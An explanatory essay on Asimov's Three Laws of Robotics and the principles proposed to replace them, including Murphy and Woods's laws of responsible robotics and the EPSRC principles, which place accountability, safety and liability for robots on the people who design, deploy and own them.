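# Principles for responsible robotics that replace Asimov's Three Laws with human accountability

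## What the Three Laws ask of a robot, and what accountability asks of people

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his science fiction. They require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Since 2009, roboticists, lawyers and philosophers have drafted replacements that instead place duties on the people who design, sell, deploy, supervise or own robots. Much of that work concerns accountability, which roughly means that someone has to explain a robot's actions to someone else who can act on the explanation.

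### The laws and their ranking

Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in print two years later. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer count them off on his fingers:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must do whatever human beings tell it to do, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
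3. It must also keep itself from being destroyed, unless that would mean breaking either of the other two laws.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a robot that keeps a shared office kitchen clean and stocked. Suppose it ran on the Three Laws. If someone told it to put drain cleaner in a colleague's mug, it would refuse, because the First Law outranks the Second. If someone told it to fish a fork out of a running waste disposal unit, it would reach in and lose its gripper, because the Second Law outranks the Third. If a worker fainted against the hot stove, it would have to drop the plates it was stacking and pull the worker clear, because the First Law also forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction.

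The Three Laws rank a robot's duties but not the people who give it orders. The information-technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993) points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that they give nobody, not even the robot's owner, a special claim on its obedience. For example, a visitor to an office kitchen could cancel the office manager's order to a robot there.

Asimov was tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its maker, and he wanted robots that seemed to be designed by competent engineers. But his stories still needed conflict, so the laws had to be able to go wrong. He later wrote, in a passage that Clarke quotes, that they had "just enough ambiguity" to keep providing it. Some plots depend on the meaning of *harm*. In one, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. Other plots depend on what a robot knows. For example, a human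 tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and the drinker dies although neither robot has knowingly injured anyone.

### Runaround

The problem in *Runaround* does not depend on what any word means. The engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan have come to Mercury to look into reopening a mining station. The photo-cell banks that shield them from the sun are failing, and repairing them requires selenium. Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back. Donovan has tracked Speedy by radio for two of those hours, during which it has circled the pool four times.

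Powell works out why. Each law acts on the robot's brain as a force of varying strength, which Asimov calls a potential. Speedy is very expensive, so its manufacturer has made the Third Law stronger than usual. Donovan thought the errand was routine and gave the order casually, so the Second Law is weaker than usual. Carbon monoxide in the volcanic gas near the pool attacks the iron in Speedy's body, and the danger grows as the robot gets closer.

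The order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength O, while self-protection pushes it away with a strength D(r), which increases as its distance r from the pool decreases. Speedy goes forward where O is greater than D(r) and turns back where D(r) is greater, so it ends up at the distance where O = D(r). The points at that distance form a ring around the pool.

The engineers' first repair fails for the same reason. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, and the heat breaks the acid down, releasing more carbon monoxide. D rises and Speedy retreats until the two forces balance again further out. When the gas drifts away, Speedy returns to its old path. Powell then walks into sunlight that will kill him and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan sends the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium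 at all costs, and it returns in about forty-two minutes.

Speedy obeyed its rules as the manufacturer built them. Under the rules as written, the Third Law gives way to any order, however casual, so the robot would have walked into the gas. But the manufacturer had replaced the strict ranking with a set of strengths and then adjusted one of them. The First Law did not help until Powell put himself in danger in front of the robot. The men's lives had depended on the selenium from the start, but Donovan's order did not mention that, and presumably Speedy did not know.

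The manufacturer contributed to this by protecting its investment, the engineer by giving a vague order, and the employer by sending two men to Mercury with one modern robot. Powell says of Speedy that "It wasn't his fault", and nobody in the story asks whose fault it was.

### Clarke's lessons for engineers

Clarke's two articles in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, published in December 1993 and January 1994, are an early attempt to draw engineering lessons from Asimov's fiction. He reads the stories as a long thought experiment about a design. He classes Speedy's trouble as a case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay. He proposes that the robot detect the deadlock and then either pick an option at random or move a little way in any direction and reassess. The small move would not have saved Speedy, because the forces on it would return it to the ring,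 whereas a donkey breaks the tie by taking one step towards a bale.

Clarke also tries to write down the further rules that Asimov's robots would need to behave as they do in the stories. A robot may not act at all unless the laws govern its actions. It may not help to build a robot that is exempt from them. It must do the job that its programmers gave it, and it must obey any robot that ranks above it. These additions remove the simplicity that made the laws attractive, and Clarke concludes that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising a set of rules. I don't think fiction can establish this, and Asimov's fiction certainly can't. He picked his cases because the rules failed in them, so they illustrate how rules can go wrong but not how often they do.

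Clarke's practical advice, which does not depend on that conclusion, is to use the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test, use and maintain a system. Engineers should study the technology in use and treat the human procedures around it as part of the system. Someone should check that a robot's controls are working, and someone else should verify that those checks are done properly. People should keep making the decisions that cannot be reduced to a known procedure. The law should also settle in advance who answers for harm, so that everyone involved takes care to prevent it. Assigning that responsibility is easy in Asimov's fiction because the manufacturer usually still owns its robots.

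### The laws as proposals for real machines

Governments have taken the laws more literally than Clarke did. In *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, the Lund University researchers Hedlund and Persson (2024) record that South Korea drew up a robot ethics charter in 2007 that an official said would reflect the laws. The charter's 2018 revision leaves them out. The European Parliament suggested the laws as guiding ethical principles for robots in 2016, but after heavy criticism the suggestion did not return in later work on AI ethics guidelines.

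Some individuals still propose the Three Laws as protection against dangerous AI. The cryptocurrency investor Tyler Winklevoss has done so, according to РБК-Украина's *Законы робототехники для ИИ* ("Laws of robotics for AI"), a Ukrainian news report that relays the American site Gizmodo. As a counterexample, the report describes an AI that breaks into the banking system and steals billions, which would be a catastrophe even though it does no direct physical harm to anyone.

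Others want to add to the Three Laws. *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), in the science magazine Nautilus, describes the sociologist Dariusz Jemielniak's fourth law, which forbids a robot or AI to deceive people by posing as a human. Disclosure rules much like this law took effect in 2026 in the European Union and, for companion chatbots, in California. But, as Nautilus notes, those rules govern the companies that make the machines, and nobody has built them into the machines' code.

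### Functional and operational morality

Suppose the kitchen robot mops the floor at noon, just as office workers come in for lunch, and one slips and breaks a wrist. One could say the robot should have recognised that people were coming, foreseen that someone might fall, and waited. This view assumes that robots have *functional morality*, meaning they can perceive and reason well enough to make moral decisions themselves. Asimov's laws depend on this assumption because a robot cannot obey the First Law unless it can tell what a human is and what will hurt one.

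*Operational morality* is the link between what a robot does and the choices of the people who build, commission, deploy and handle it. With an office mopping robot, for example, somebody set the schedule, somebody at the manufacturer decided to leave out a sensor that detects people, and somebody at the office bought that model. These choices matter however intelligent the robot is.

A robot's autonomy is the extent to which it senses, decides and acts without a person directing each step. A kitchen robot that notices crumbs and chooses when to mop has more autonomy than one that runs at fixed hours, and one that a cleaner steers from a desk has very little. A clever robot may have a lot of autonomy, but that does not make it a moral agent. Hedlund and Persson hold that responsibility requires awareness of and control over one's actions, and that today's robots do not understand their actions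 or the consequences.

*Human oversight* means that a person monitors an autonomous system and can intervene or stop it. In the office, this might be a facilities worker with a camera feed and a stop button. *Runaround* contains a crude version. The station's older robots will not move without a human rider, a restriction their makers added when a ban on robots looked likely. The restriction makes them useless for fetching the selenium, because a rider in a protective suit would not survive the sun long enough to reach the pool and return.

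### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see that something goes well, from backward-looking responsibility, which means being the one to whom others rightly attribute a failure. Before the accident, the facilities manager has a duty to keep the kitchen floor safe. Afterwards, people want to know whether the failure was hers.

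Causing harm is not enough to make someone accountable for it. The robot's mopping caused the fall, but so, in a way, did the colleague who spilt the juice it was mopping up. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger is causally responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ask him to explain it. Hedlund and Persson say that moral responsibility also requires awareness and control, so someone who causes harm unintentionally may not deserve blame. They do not excuse ignorance of moral norms. They also think full control may be too much to demand of the developer of a learning system, and they cite philosophers who would accept supervision instead, of the kind a parent has over a small child.

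*Accountability* is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Cranefield and Oren call the first party the accountor and the second the accountee. They aim to develop software that can take either role, but they begin by surveying how people hold each other to account in government, health care, management and other fields. One review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions of the term, but most scholars agree on a core. Cranefield and Oren adopt the researcher Schillemans's division of the process into three phases.

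In the information phase the accountor, here the facilities manager, tells the office's safety committee what the robot did, when, and on whose schedule. In the debating phase the committee asks her whether anyone had complained about wet floors and why the robot was scheduled for noon. She answers, and defends the choice if she can. In the judgment phase the committee decides whether her conduct was acceptable and what should follow. It might discipline her, compensate the injured worker, correct the immediate fault, or change the procedure so that the accident does not recur.

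The committee's power is limited because an accountor answers only within some domain. The manager can explain the schedule but probably not the software. To learn about the software, the committee would have to question the manufacturer, if it has any standing to do so. Cranefield and Oren describe a chart that businesses use to assign roles, in which several people may be responsible for carrying out an activity but only one, who has the final yes or no, is accountable for it.

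Accounts also take different forms. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. The steward of an estate instead produced figures that an auditor could check against a clear standard. A robot's log is more like the steward's figures. It can show that the robot mopped at 12:04, but a person has to argue that mopping at lunchtime was reasonable.

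Publishing the log would not be enough by itself. Cranefield and Oren report political scientist Jonathan Fox's view that an institution offers only an opaque kind of transparency if it releases information but doesn't answer questions. When outsiders can demand answers, they have a soft form of accountability. The hard form also requires a power to punish or compensate.

Legal liability is narrower. It imposes consequences, such as a fine or damages, for conduct or harm, and it can exist without accountability. If the robot's manufacturer settled the worker's claim and refused to discuss the software, it would have paid for the accident without explaining it. Accountability can also exist without liability. Cranefield and Oren describe a contractor who demonstrably followed every health and safety regulation. The contractor may have no case to answer, but a tribunal can still hear the account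 and recommend new precautions to prevent a second accident.

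## Murphy and Woods's laws for the whole human–robot system

In July 2009 two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, published in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* three laws to replace Asimov's. Murphy, of Texas A&M University, works on rescue robots, which crews send into collapsed buildings and other places too dangerous for people. Woods, of Ohio State University, studies how automation fails and how people cope when it does. Murphy and Woods hold that the people with a stake in what a robot does are responsible for its successes and failures.

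A rescue robot works with both the people who operate it and the people who need help. Murphy discusses her own robots in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the blog of her rescue-robotics centre, CRASAR, that shares the paper's title. She recalls that they moved, communicated and sensed poorly in the field, but that their biggest limitation was how badly they suited the people using them. She also remembers a researcher who told the press that a robot satisfied the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was avoiding sources of heat, which include people.

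The paper began when Woods read *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book about teaching robots right from wrong, which annoyed him so much that he texted Murphy to drop everything and read it too. She drafted the alternative laws one Saturday morning, and Woods added examples of automation going wrong. In *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), an Ohio State University press release about the paper, he complains that people expect robots to be "a perfect version of ourselves". Murphy said that Asimov's laws were "a literary device" and that people should let go of them as a standard for robot ethics.

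Murphy and Woods asked roboticists to resist public pressure to discuss robots in Asimov's terms, but other people have kept using his laws. Twelve years later, in the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics*, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck (2021) said that journalists and policymakers often reply that Asimov has already solved machine ethics. Engineers also cite the laws. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) introduces them as the best-known ethical boundary in robotics, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes them among its hand-written rule sets for robots.

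### The case against Asimov's laws

Murphy and Woods consider Asimov's First Law out of date because armed forces were already putting weapons on robots. The South Korean government, for example, had posted videos of robotic border guards. Murphy and Woods add that robots in 2009 could not have followed the law anyway, because they could not reliably recognise a human, judge a person's intentions or interpret a scene. Commercial security systems still had trouble recognising the face of someone standing in a fixed position. Many robots that supposedly recognised people relied on heat or motion, which works only in restricted settings. Such robots act on an internal model of their surroundings and cannot detect when the model is wrong.

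Murphy and Woods's biggest objection to the First Law is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. In law, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. This objection would hold even if robots could see perfectly. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Manufacturers and other organisations commonly blame human error even when the system was running autonomously. Murphy and Woods say that a robot could count as a moral agent only if others could hold the robot itself to account.

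Murphy and Woods argue against the Second Law that computers could turn speech into words but could not take part in open-ended conversation. Current language models can, so this objection is out of date. A related objection has held up better, namely that people also give directions through gestures, posture and facial expressions, and that experienced teams use private codes an outsider would miss.

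Murphy and Woods do find a useful idea in the Second Law, that a robot should take notice of people. They ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor need only avoid hitting someone or should also say "excuse me" or nod its camera. They also wonder whether a bystander would realise they could report a fire using the two-way radio on a robot in a public place.

Murphy and Woods complain that engineers don't follow the Third Law enough. A Roomba, a cheap robot vacuum cleaner, can detect a staircase before falling down it, while many expensive commercial robots cannot fully protect themselves. Designers of bomb-disposal robots leave safety entirely to a remote operator, who works through a poor interface with a time delay and may be tired or overloaded. Murphy and Woods compare this to an astronaut on another planet having to ask mission control for permission to duck.

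### The replacements

Murphy and Woods propose these laws:

1. **The deployment law.** "A human may not deploy a robot without the human–robot work system", which is the robot together with its operators, procedures, interfaces and organisation, "meeting the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics."
2. **The role law.** "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles."
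3. **The transfer law.** "A robot must be endowed with sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", meaning enough freedom to act in the circumstances it is in, "as long as such protection provides smooth transfer of control to other agents", human or machine, "consistent with the first and second laws."

The names in bold are not theirs, but they help to keep these laws apart from Asimov's.

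The deployment law applies to people and covers much more than the machine. Deploying a good robot with an exhausted operator could violate it. Murphy and Woods hold up medical devices as an example because manufacturers carry out *failure mode and effects analysis* on them. An engineer doing this lists the ways each part could fail, works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and deals with the serious ones before anyone uses the device. For a mobile robot, the list would include a dead battery, a jammed track and a lost radio signal.

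Researchers who build mobile robots have been less careful. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University team set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the necessary permissions, and had to stop in Kansas. Murphy and Woods say some research groups would rather ask for forgiveness than permission. They want such groups to do more than obey the law, partly because one accident can end a whole branch of robotics research even if the operators did nothing illegal.

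Murphy and Woods say a responsible team writes a safety plan and emergency checklists, which need not be long. It protects the robot against intruders, both over the network and in person, even during development. It installs an event recorder (a "black box") so that investigators can see what the robot was doing when something went wrong and engineers can debug it. It also decides in advance what the robot will do when it loses contact, such as returning home if the radio fails or stopping if it loses GPS. Neither response was a standard feature in 2009.

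Murphy and Woods argue that developers don't have to predict a particular failure to prepare for one. An engineer may not know which wall will block the radio, but something almost certainly will, so the design should let the robot and its crew recover.

The role law replaces Asimov's hierarchy, in which every human is a superior and everything a human says to a robot is an order. Murphy and Woods want designers to fit the robot's responses to its relationship with each person. It might ignore a hacker. If someone gives an order beyond their authority, it might answer "please have your superior confirm your request". A police robot might warn a person that interfering with it could be an offence. The robot should also communicate in a way that suits the person, so it might speak to a stranger but signal to a trained team by its position.

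### Guarded motion and envelope protection

The transfer law requires a robot to be able to look after itself and hand over control smoothly. In Woods's example, nobody normally wants a robot to drive off a ledge, but occasionally a person needs it to, and then the robot has to pass control to the right person.

*Guarded motion* is one way to do this, and it has existed since the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but software on board blocks any move that would hit an obstacle, break a speed limit or cross a boundary, unless the driver explicitly overrides the block. Suppose an operator watching a delayed video feed pushes the joystick forward when the robot is a metre from a stairwell. The robot may fall before she sees the edge, unless guarded motion stops it there. If she knows that a drop is only ten centimetres, she can order the robot to go on.

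By the late 1980s engineers had developed guarded motion into something like reflexes. Murphy and Woods suspect that guarded motion never spread further mainly because of the cost of the extra sensors. Customers tend to be far too confident that nothing unusual will happen, so they see little reason to pay for the sensors.

*Envelope protection* in aircraft leaves the human less control. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If a pilot pulls the nose up so steeply that the wings are about to lose lift, the software can limit the angle. When a danger develops faster than a person can react, designers may prevent the pilot from overriding the software.

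Murphy and Woods cite this practice with approval, so they don't think that a human should always have the last word. They want designers to work out when the robot is better informed or more capable than the person, for example because of a radio delay, and to divide authority accordingly. Designers also have to identify which kinds of situation require a handover and specify how it happens. A person might take over in an emergency, or before a part of the mission that the robot probably can't manage. Decades of research on pilots and autopilots had already shown that bumpy transfers of control contribute to failures, and Murphy and Woods say that designers who disregard this research violate an ethical obligation. Whether people can take over in time is a separate question that needs evidence from real systems.

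### A rescue robot under both sets of laws

Suppose a fire crew sends a robot into a collapsed apartment block. An operator in the street drives it by radio. The robot has a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a small arm. It finds a man with his leg under a concrete slab, and then the radio link fails. A neighbour who has crawled in shouts at the robot to pull the man out.

Asimov's First Law forbids the robot to injure the man or to let him come to harm by doing nothing. Pulling might free him or bring the slab down, and waiting might kill him. To obey, the robot would have to weigh those risks about as well as an experienced rescuer, using a camera and a microphone. The Second Law gives the neighbour the same authority as the fire chief, so the robot has to obey his order to pull unless it determines that pulling would hurt the man. A robot that has no information about how concrete behaves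 would detect no conflict and pull. If the ceiling then began to crack and the neighbour shouted at the robot to stay, it would have to obey, because the Third Law puts orders ahead of the robot's own safety. The crew could lose the robot without any benefit.

Under Murphy and Woods's laws, much of the work happens before the crew leaves the fire station. The deployment law requires someone to consider beforehand what the robot should do if the link fails. Driving back until the signal returns would be sensible in an empty corridor, but beside a trapped man the tracks could shift the rubble holding up the slab. The crew might therefore decide that a robot near a casualty should stop, hold its arm still, leave its light on and keep recording, then back out slowly if the link is still down after ten minutes.

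The neighbour is not part of the crew, so under the role law the robot does not pull when he tells it to. But it shouldn't ignore him, because he can crawl out and tell the crew where the trapped man is, and a recorded message could ask him to do that. The trapped man has no rank in the crew, but the robot should move off his hand if he shouts that it is on it.

The transfer law lets the robot back away from a cracking ceiling without waiting for permission it can't receive, provided that moving does not endanger the man. When the link returns, the robot should show the operator where it is and what it did while out of contact, then wait for her to confirm that she has control before it obeys the joystick. Her last picture is several minutes old, and she may still be pushing the stick forward.

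Neither set of laws guarantees that the man survives. A very capable robot following Asimov's laws might pull at the right moment and save him, while the fire crew's robot sat still for ten minutes. But if he died while the crew's robot waited, an inquiry could ask the crew why they had chosen ten minutes and whether they had tested the procedure. Under Asimov's laws, the inquiry could examine only the robot's judgement.

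### Who decides what the highest standards are

The deployment law has little effect unless someone sets the standards and checks that people meet them. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices and has standards that manufacturers can follow when they analyze failures. A new kind of robot may have no comparable regulator or standards. "Highest" is also ambiguous. It could mean the strictest standard in force somewhere or the best that anyone could achieve, which a small fire department could probably never afford.

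Murphy and Woods suggest that developers ask themselves what experts from the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the magazine, would say about their robot's safety and their professionalism if those experts wrote about the robot after an accident. This is a good question for a conscientious developer, but a team that would rather apologise afterwards than ask permission first may well judge itself too favourably. At the robot competitions that Murphy and Woods praise, the organisers, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, insist on safe operating areas, clear emergency plans and safety officers rather than relying on the entrants' own judgement.

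The law also does not specify which human it binds. For the rescue robot, it could be the operator, the fire chief or the city that bought the machine. In Cranefield and Oren's terms, the law identifies an accountor only vaguely and provides no accountee with the power to question the accountor or impose consequences. Murphy and Woods discuss product liability and government regulation, so they may have expected existing institutions to take that role.

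Another difficulty is that the deployment law has no counterpart to Asimov's ban on harm through inaction. Suppose the fire crew's only robot has an old radio that falls short of the highest standard. Under a literal reading of the law, the crew must leave the robot in the truck while the man lies under the slab. Murphy and Woods could answer that the law also refers to standards of ethics, and that an ethical crew would consider the emergency. That seems reasonable, but the crew would then have to decide under pressure what the highest standard requires.

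### Whether robots can recognise roles

Murphy and Woods criticise the First Law because robots can't reliably recognise people, yet their own role law requires a robot to tell a firefighter from a neighbour, possibly in dust and darkness. They accept that this will take significant research. Ohio State University describes a more modest version, in which designers build the robot to respond to a suitable set of orders from a limited number of people.

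A crew could implement that version by giving each member an electronic badge. The robot would then recognise only the badge, so it would obey a thief with a stolen one and refuse a surgeon without one. Designers could limit the damage by having the robot obey "pull" only from the crew but "stop" from anyone, since a needless stop usually does little harm.

Murphy and Woods claim that their laws were more feasible than Asimov's with the technology of the time. This claim is most convincing for the deployment law, because a team could start using checklists, recorders and safety officers straight away. The other two laws require robots that are better at dealing with people. Murphy and Woods acknowledge the irony that a more autonomous robot has to coordinate with others in more sophisticated ways. For example, a robot that can drive itself out of the building needs to know who the neighbour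 is, which it wouldn't if it drove only while someone held down a button.

### The objection that the new laws still need a moral robot

Robert Hoffman, an editor of the magazine, helped Murphy and Woods publish their paper. In 2016 he and the British computing-ethics researcher Neil McBride criticised it in the same magazine. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), a summary of their article, they objected that both Asimov's laws and the Murphy–Woods laws assume that a robot can make moral decisions, when such decisions depend on how the human and the machine rely on each other.

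Murphy and Woods could accept the point about dependence, since they had already made a similar one. They treat people and robots as a joint system, in which even a capable robot is part of social and cognitive relationships. They would probably reject the claim that their laws need a moral robot. The deployment law binds a human, and they explain that the role law requires people to build robots whose interactions fit the roles in a given place. The rescue robot needs no moral understanding to refuse to pull, because it is carrying out the crew's earlier decision about whose orders count.

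This answer works best for situations that the crew foresaw. Suppose the neighbour says he is a doctor and shouts that the man will bleed to death unless the robot moves its arm. The crew never planned for this, and nobody can reach the robot by radio. Its next action will matter morally, and a rule such as "when in doubt, stay still" may produce the wrong result. The crew would still be answerable for choosing that rule. But the more freedom designers give the robot to depart from the rule, the more it needs the judgement that Hoffman and McBride say the laws presuppose.

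The wording of the laws also invites the objection. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) separates robot ethics, which are ethics for humans, from machine ethics, which are ethics for robots, and considers robot ethics more pressing. The deployment law clearly belongs to robot ethics. The role and transfer laws begin "A robot must", which makes them look like machine ethics, although people would have to design the responses and provide the autonomy.

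According to CRASAR, Murphy insisted on three laws that mirrored Asimov's, as a literary convention to make a point. She also agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over.

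## Rules for the people who make, own and use robots

Fourteen months after Murphy and Woods published their laws, a group in Britain started from scratch and wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), had invited people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to a retreat about robotics. The EPSRC put the rules online in 2011, and the journal *Connection Science* formally published them in 2017.

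Nobody had asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day drafting one, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She was one of the fourteen people who wrote the principles. The funders feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. But according to Bryson, the participants themselves insisted that robots are not responsible parties in law and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. They expected this to anger some of their colleagues.

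### The five principles

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, give each rule in a semi-legal version and a plainer one, followed by a commentary. Slightly condensed, the rules are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, unless national security requires it.
2. Responsibility lies with people and never with the robot. They should design and operate robots, as far as they practicably can, to respect existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
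3. Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The first rule treats robots like knives and guns, which most societies allow but control. It would stop a company from selling security robots with built-in guns to shopping centres. But it covers only design, so it would not stop a police force from strapping explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and sending it to kill a gunman.

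The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson says most participants had pacifist wishes, but armed forces were already using robots as weapons, and a document that opened with a principle everyone knew to be false would have had less influence. In a note she added in 2023, she says the rule allows lethal robots in war but not in policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. But police also use force to defend other people. The phrase "national security" is also looser than "war", and a government could presumably apply it to a counter-terrorism unit.

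The second rule is meant to remind designers that a robot can do its job well and still break the law. Boden and colleagues describe a care robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The monitoring may be medically useful, but the person has the right to privacy and to refuse treatment. The designers might therefore add an off switch and limit how long anyone keeps the data.

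Users and owners also have duties under this rule. A user may make a robot do something its designer did not foresee, and a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise the child. Boden and colleagues say that if a robot breaks the law, one or more humans will always be legally and morally responsible. That is a decision about where to place responsibility, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone involved knew enough, or had enough control, to deserve blame.

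The third rule extends ordinary consumer protection to robots. Shoppers can already rely on safety marks, national and international standards, and tests for household appliances and toys. Boden and colleagues want the robotics industry to adopt or develop similar tests, including tests of how well a robot resists hackers, before selling robots.

An earlier draft of this rule guaranteed manufacturers and owners the right to build "self defence" into a robot, but the group deleted the phrase. They accept that an owner may want to protect a robot, as people protect cars with alarms and factories with guards, but they don't think anyone should arm a robot to protect itself. A delivery robot could sound a siren when a thief picked it up, but it could not give him an electric shock. This is stricter than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had committed something like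 an assault without a reasonable excuse. However, the ban on armed self-defence appears only in the commentary, so a company that read just the five rules would not find it.

The group found the fourth rule the hardest to phrase. They had in mind robot toys and companions for people who cannot look after a pet. Once an owner is attached to such a robot, the manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires and charge the family to meet them. A robot may still give an impression of intelligence if anyone dealing with it can find out what it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. Boden and colleagues compare this to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggest providing the information through a visible barcode or a public database.

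Some roboticists object that a companion robot has to deceive people to make them less lonely. Bryson doubts this, because people become attached to fictional characters and to objects that obviously have no mind. She replies that experiments could settle the question, and that if deception proved necessary, people could then weigh its harms against its benefits.

For the fifth rule, Boden and colleagues compare how Britain treats cars and pets, both of which can cause damage. A government agency, the DVLA, records a registered keeper for every car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or a cat. Boden and colleagues prefer the car model because someone may need to stop a robot that is causing harm, and the people it has hurt may want compensation. Bryson gives the example of an empty car smashed into your house. You can trace its owner through the number plate, and she wants the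 same to be true of a robot.

The group did not settle the details of a register, which might cover every robot or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as one that roams the streets or works in a school. Alternatively, each robot could come with a searchable online licence that names its manufacturer and the person who acquired it. Either way, the record would help an injured person start finding out who was responsible, but the person named would not automatically be at fault. For example, a designer and a user could share liability if a robot failed because of both a design flaw and the user's modifications.

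Seven messages to roboticists accompany the rules. Together they encourage responsible research, high standards, attention to public concerns, work with other disciplines, caution about what to publish openly, and correcting journalists who misreport robotics. Boden and colleagues describe the rules as a living document to inform debate, so a manufacturer that ignores them faces no penalty unless its conduct is already illegal.

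### The defence of robots as products

Bryson calls robots products mainly because manufacturers might otherwise escape liability by claiming that robots are special. She thinks robot makers should be just as responsible for their products working to specification as makers of cars or power tools are. The participants had all seen people become confused about what robots are and identify with them. A company or government could exploit this confusion by blaming the robot.

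Bryson also argues on ethical grounds that nobody should build a robot that is a person, because people own robots and owning a person is wrong. This argument doesn't depend on whether such a robot is possible. She allows that engineers might one day be able to make a robot that suffers, but says doing so would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. Her argument doesn't cover how to treat a suffering robot if someone builds one anyway.

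She argues that existing law should be adequate for the robots that companies manufacture and sell in Britain. She does not claim that the product model fits every robot, since one that is a unique work of art, for example, is not much like a mass-produced appliance.

### Whether anyone knows what a robot is for

The philosopher Paula Boddington (2017) doubts that treating robots as products makes them safe. In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, she points out that consumer law already requires products to be safe and fit for purpose, so the third rule adds little. But a robot's purpose may be hard to identify once it works among people and other machines.

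Her main example is a robot that helps hospital patients to drink, which could make a ward less safe even while doing exactly what its designers intended. Elderly patients often become dehydrated, partly because they can't reach or manage their drinks, and dehydration can make them confused. Suppose the robot never spills a drink, scalds anyone or gives a patient too much. The patients drink more, so some wet the bed. Staff then fit catheters, and some patients become incontinent, which is rarely reversible. These patients need specialist accommodation before they can leave, so they occupy hospital beds for longer. Other patients fall on their way to the toilet.

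A conscientious nurse who gave patients more to drink could cause the same problems. But she might also notice wet sheets, walk a patient to the toilet, or tell a colleague that someone was unsteady. The people who decided to buy a robot that serves drinks may not have listed those tasks. Boddington says such work often falls to junior staff, so senior managers and formal audits can miss it. She recommends observing the ward carefully and testing the robot where it will work.

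Replacing a person with a robot also shifts responsibilities. A manager may call it carelessness when a care assistant forgets to bring a patient water, but a technical fault when a robot's tank runs dry. Perhaps nobody on the ward will then feel responsible for noticing that the patient is thirsty. Boddington thinks that designers should help hospitals anticipate such changes, and that naming one responsible person may be unrealistic.

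Her criticism of the single responsible person applies more to the wording of the fifth rule than to the plan behind it, because Boden and colleagues expect liability to be shared in some cases. Her point about purpose is harder to answer, because even if a register directed a patient's family to the hospital, the family would still have to argue about whether the hospital or the manufacturer should have foreseen the falls.

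Boddington also wants safety to include the protection of social and moral values, such as treating patients with dignity. That definition would be so broad that an engineer could hardly certify any robot as safe. The hospital example works without the broader definition, because falls and incontinence are physical harms.

### Electronic persons

The EPSRC principles rule out blaming the robot. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested that the law might one day make some robots legal persons, which would come close to blaming them. A *legal person* is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties. It can, for example, own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It need not be human or conscious, and companies are the usual example.

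The European Parliament's subsequent resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), still refers to Asimov's laws but treats them as directed at designers, producers and operators, on the ground that nobody can convert them into machine code. According to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, members asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". Under this status, the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

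The European Parliament was worried about victims whom nobody would compensate. Suppose a delivery robot learns its own routes along the pavement and knocks a pedestrian down. Under the product liability directive then in force, she would have had to prove her injury, a defect in the robot, and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer could say that the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the dangerous behaviour later. The owner could say that he followed the manual. Parliament called for a register of advanced robots where necessary, but a register would only identify the owner, without proving that he could have foreseen and prevented the accident.

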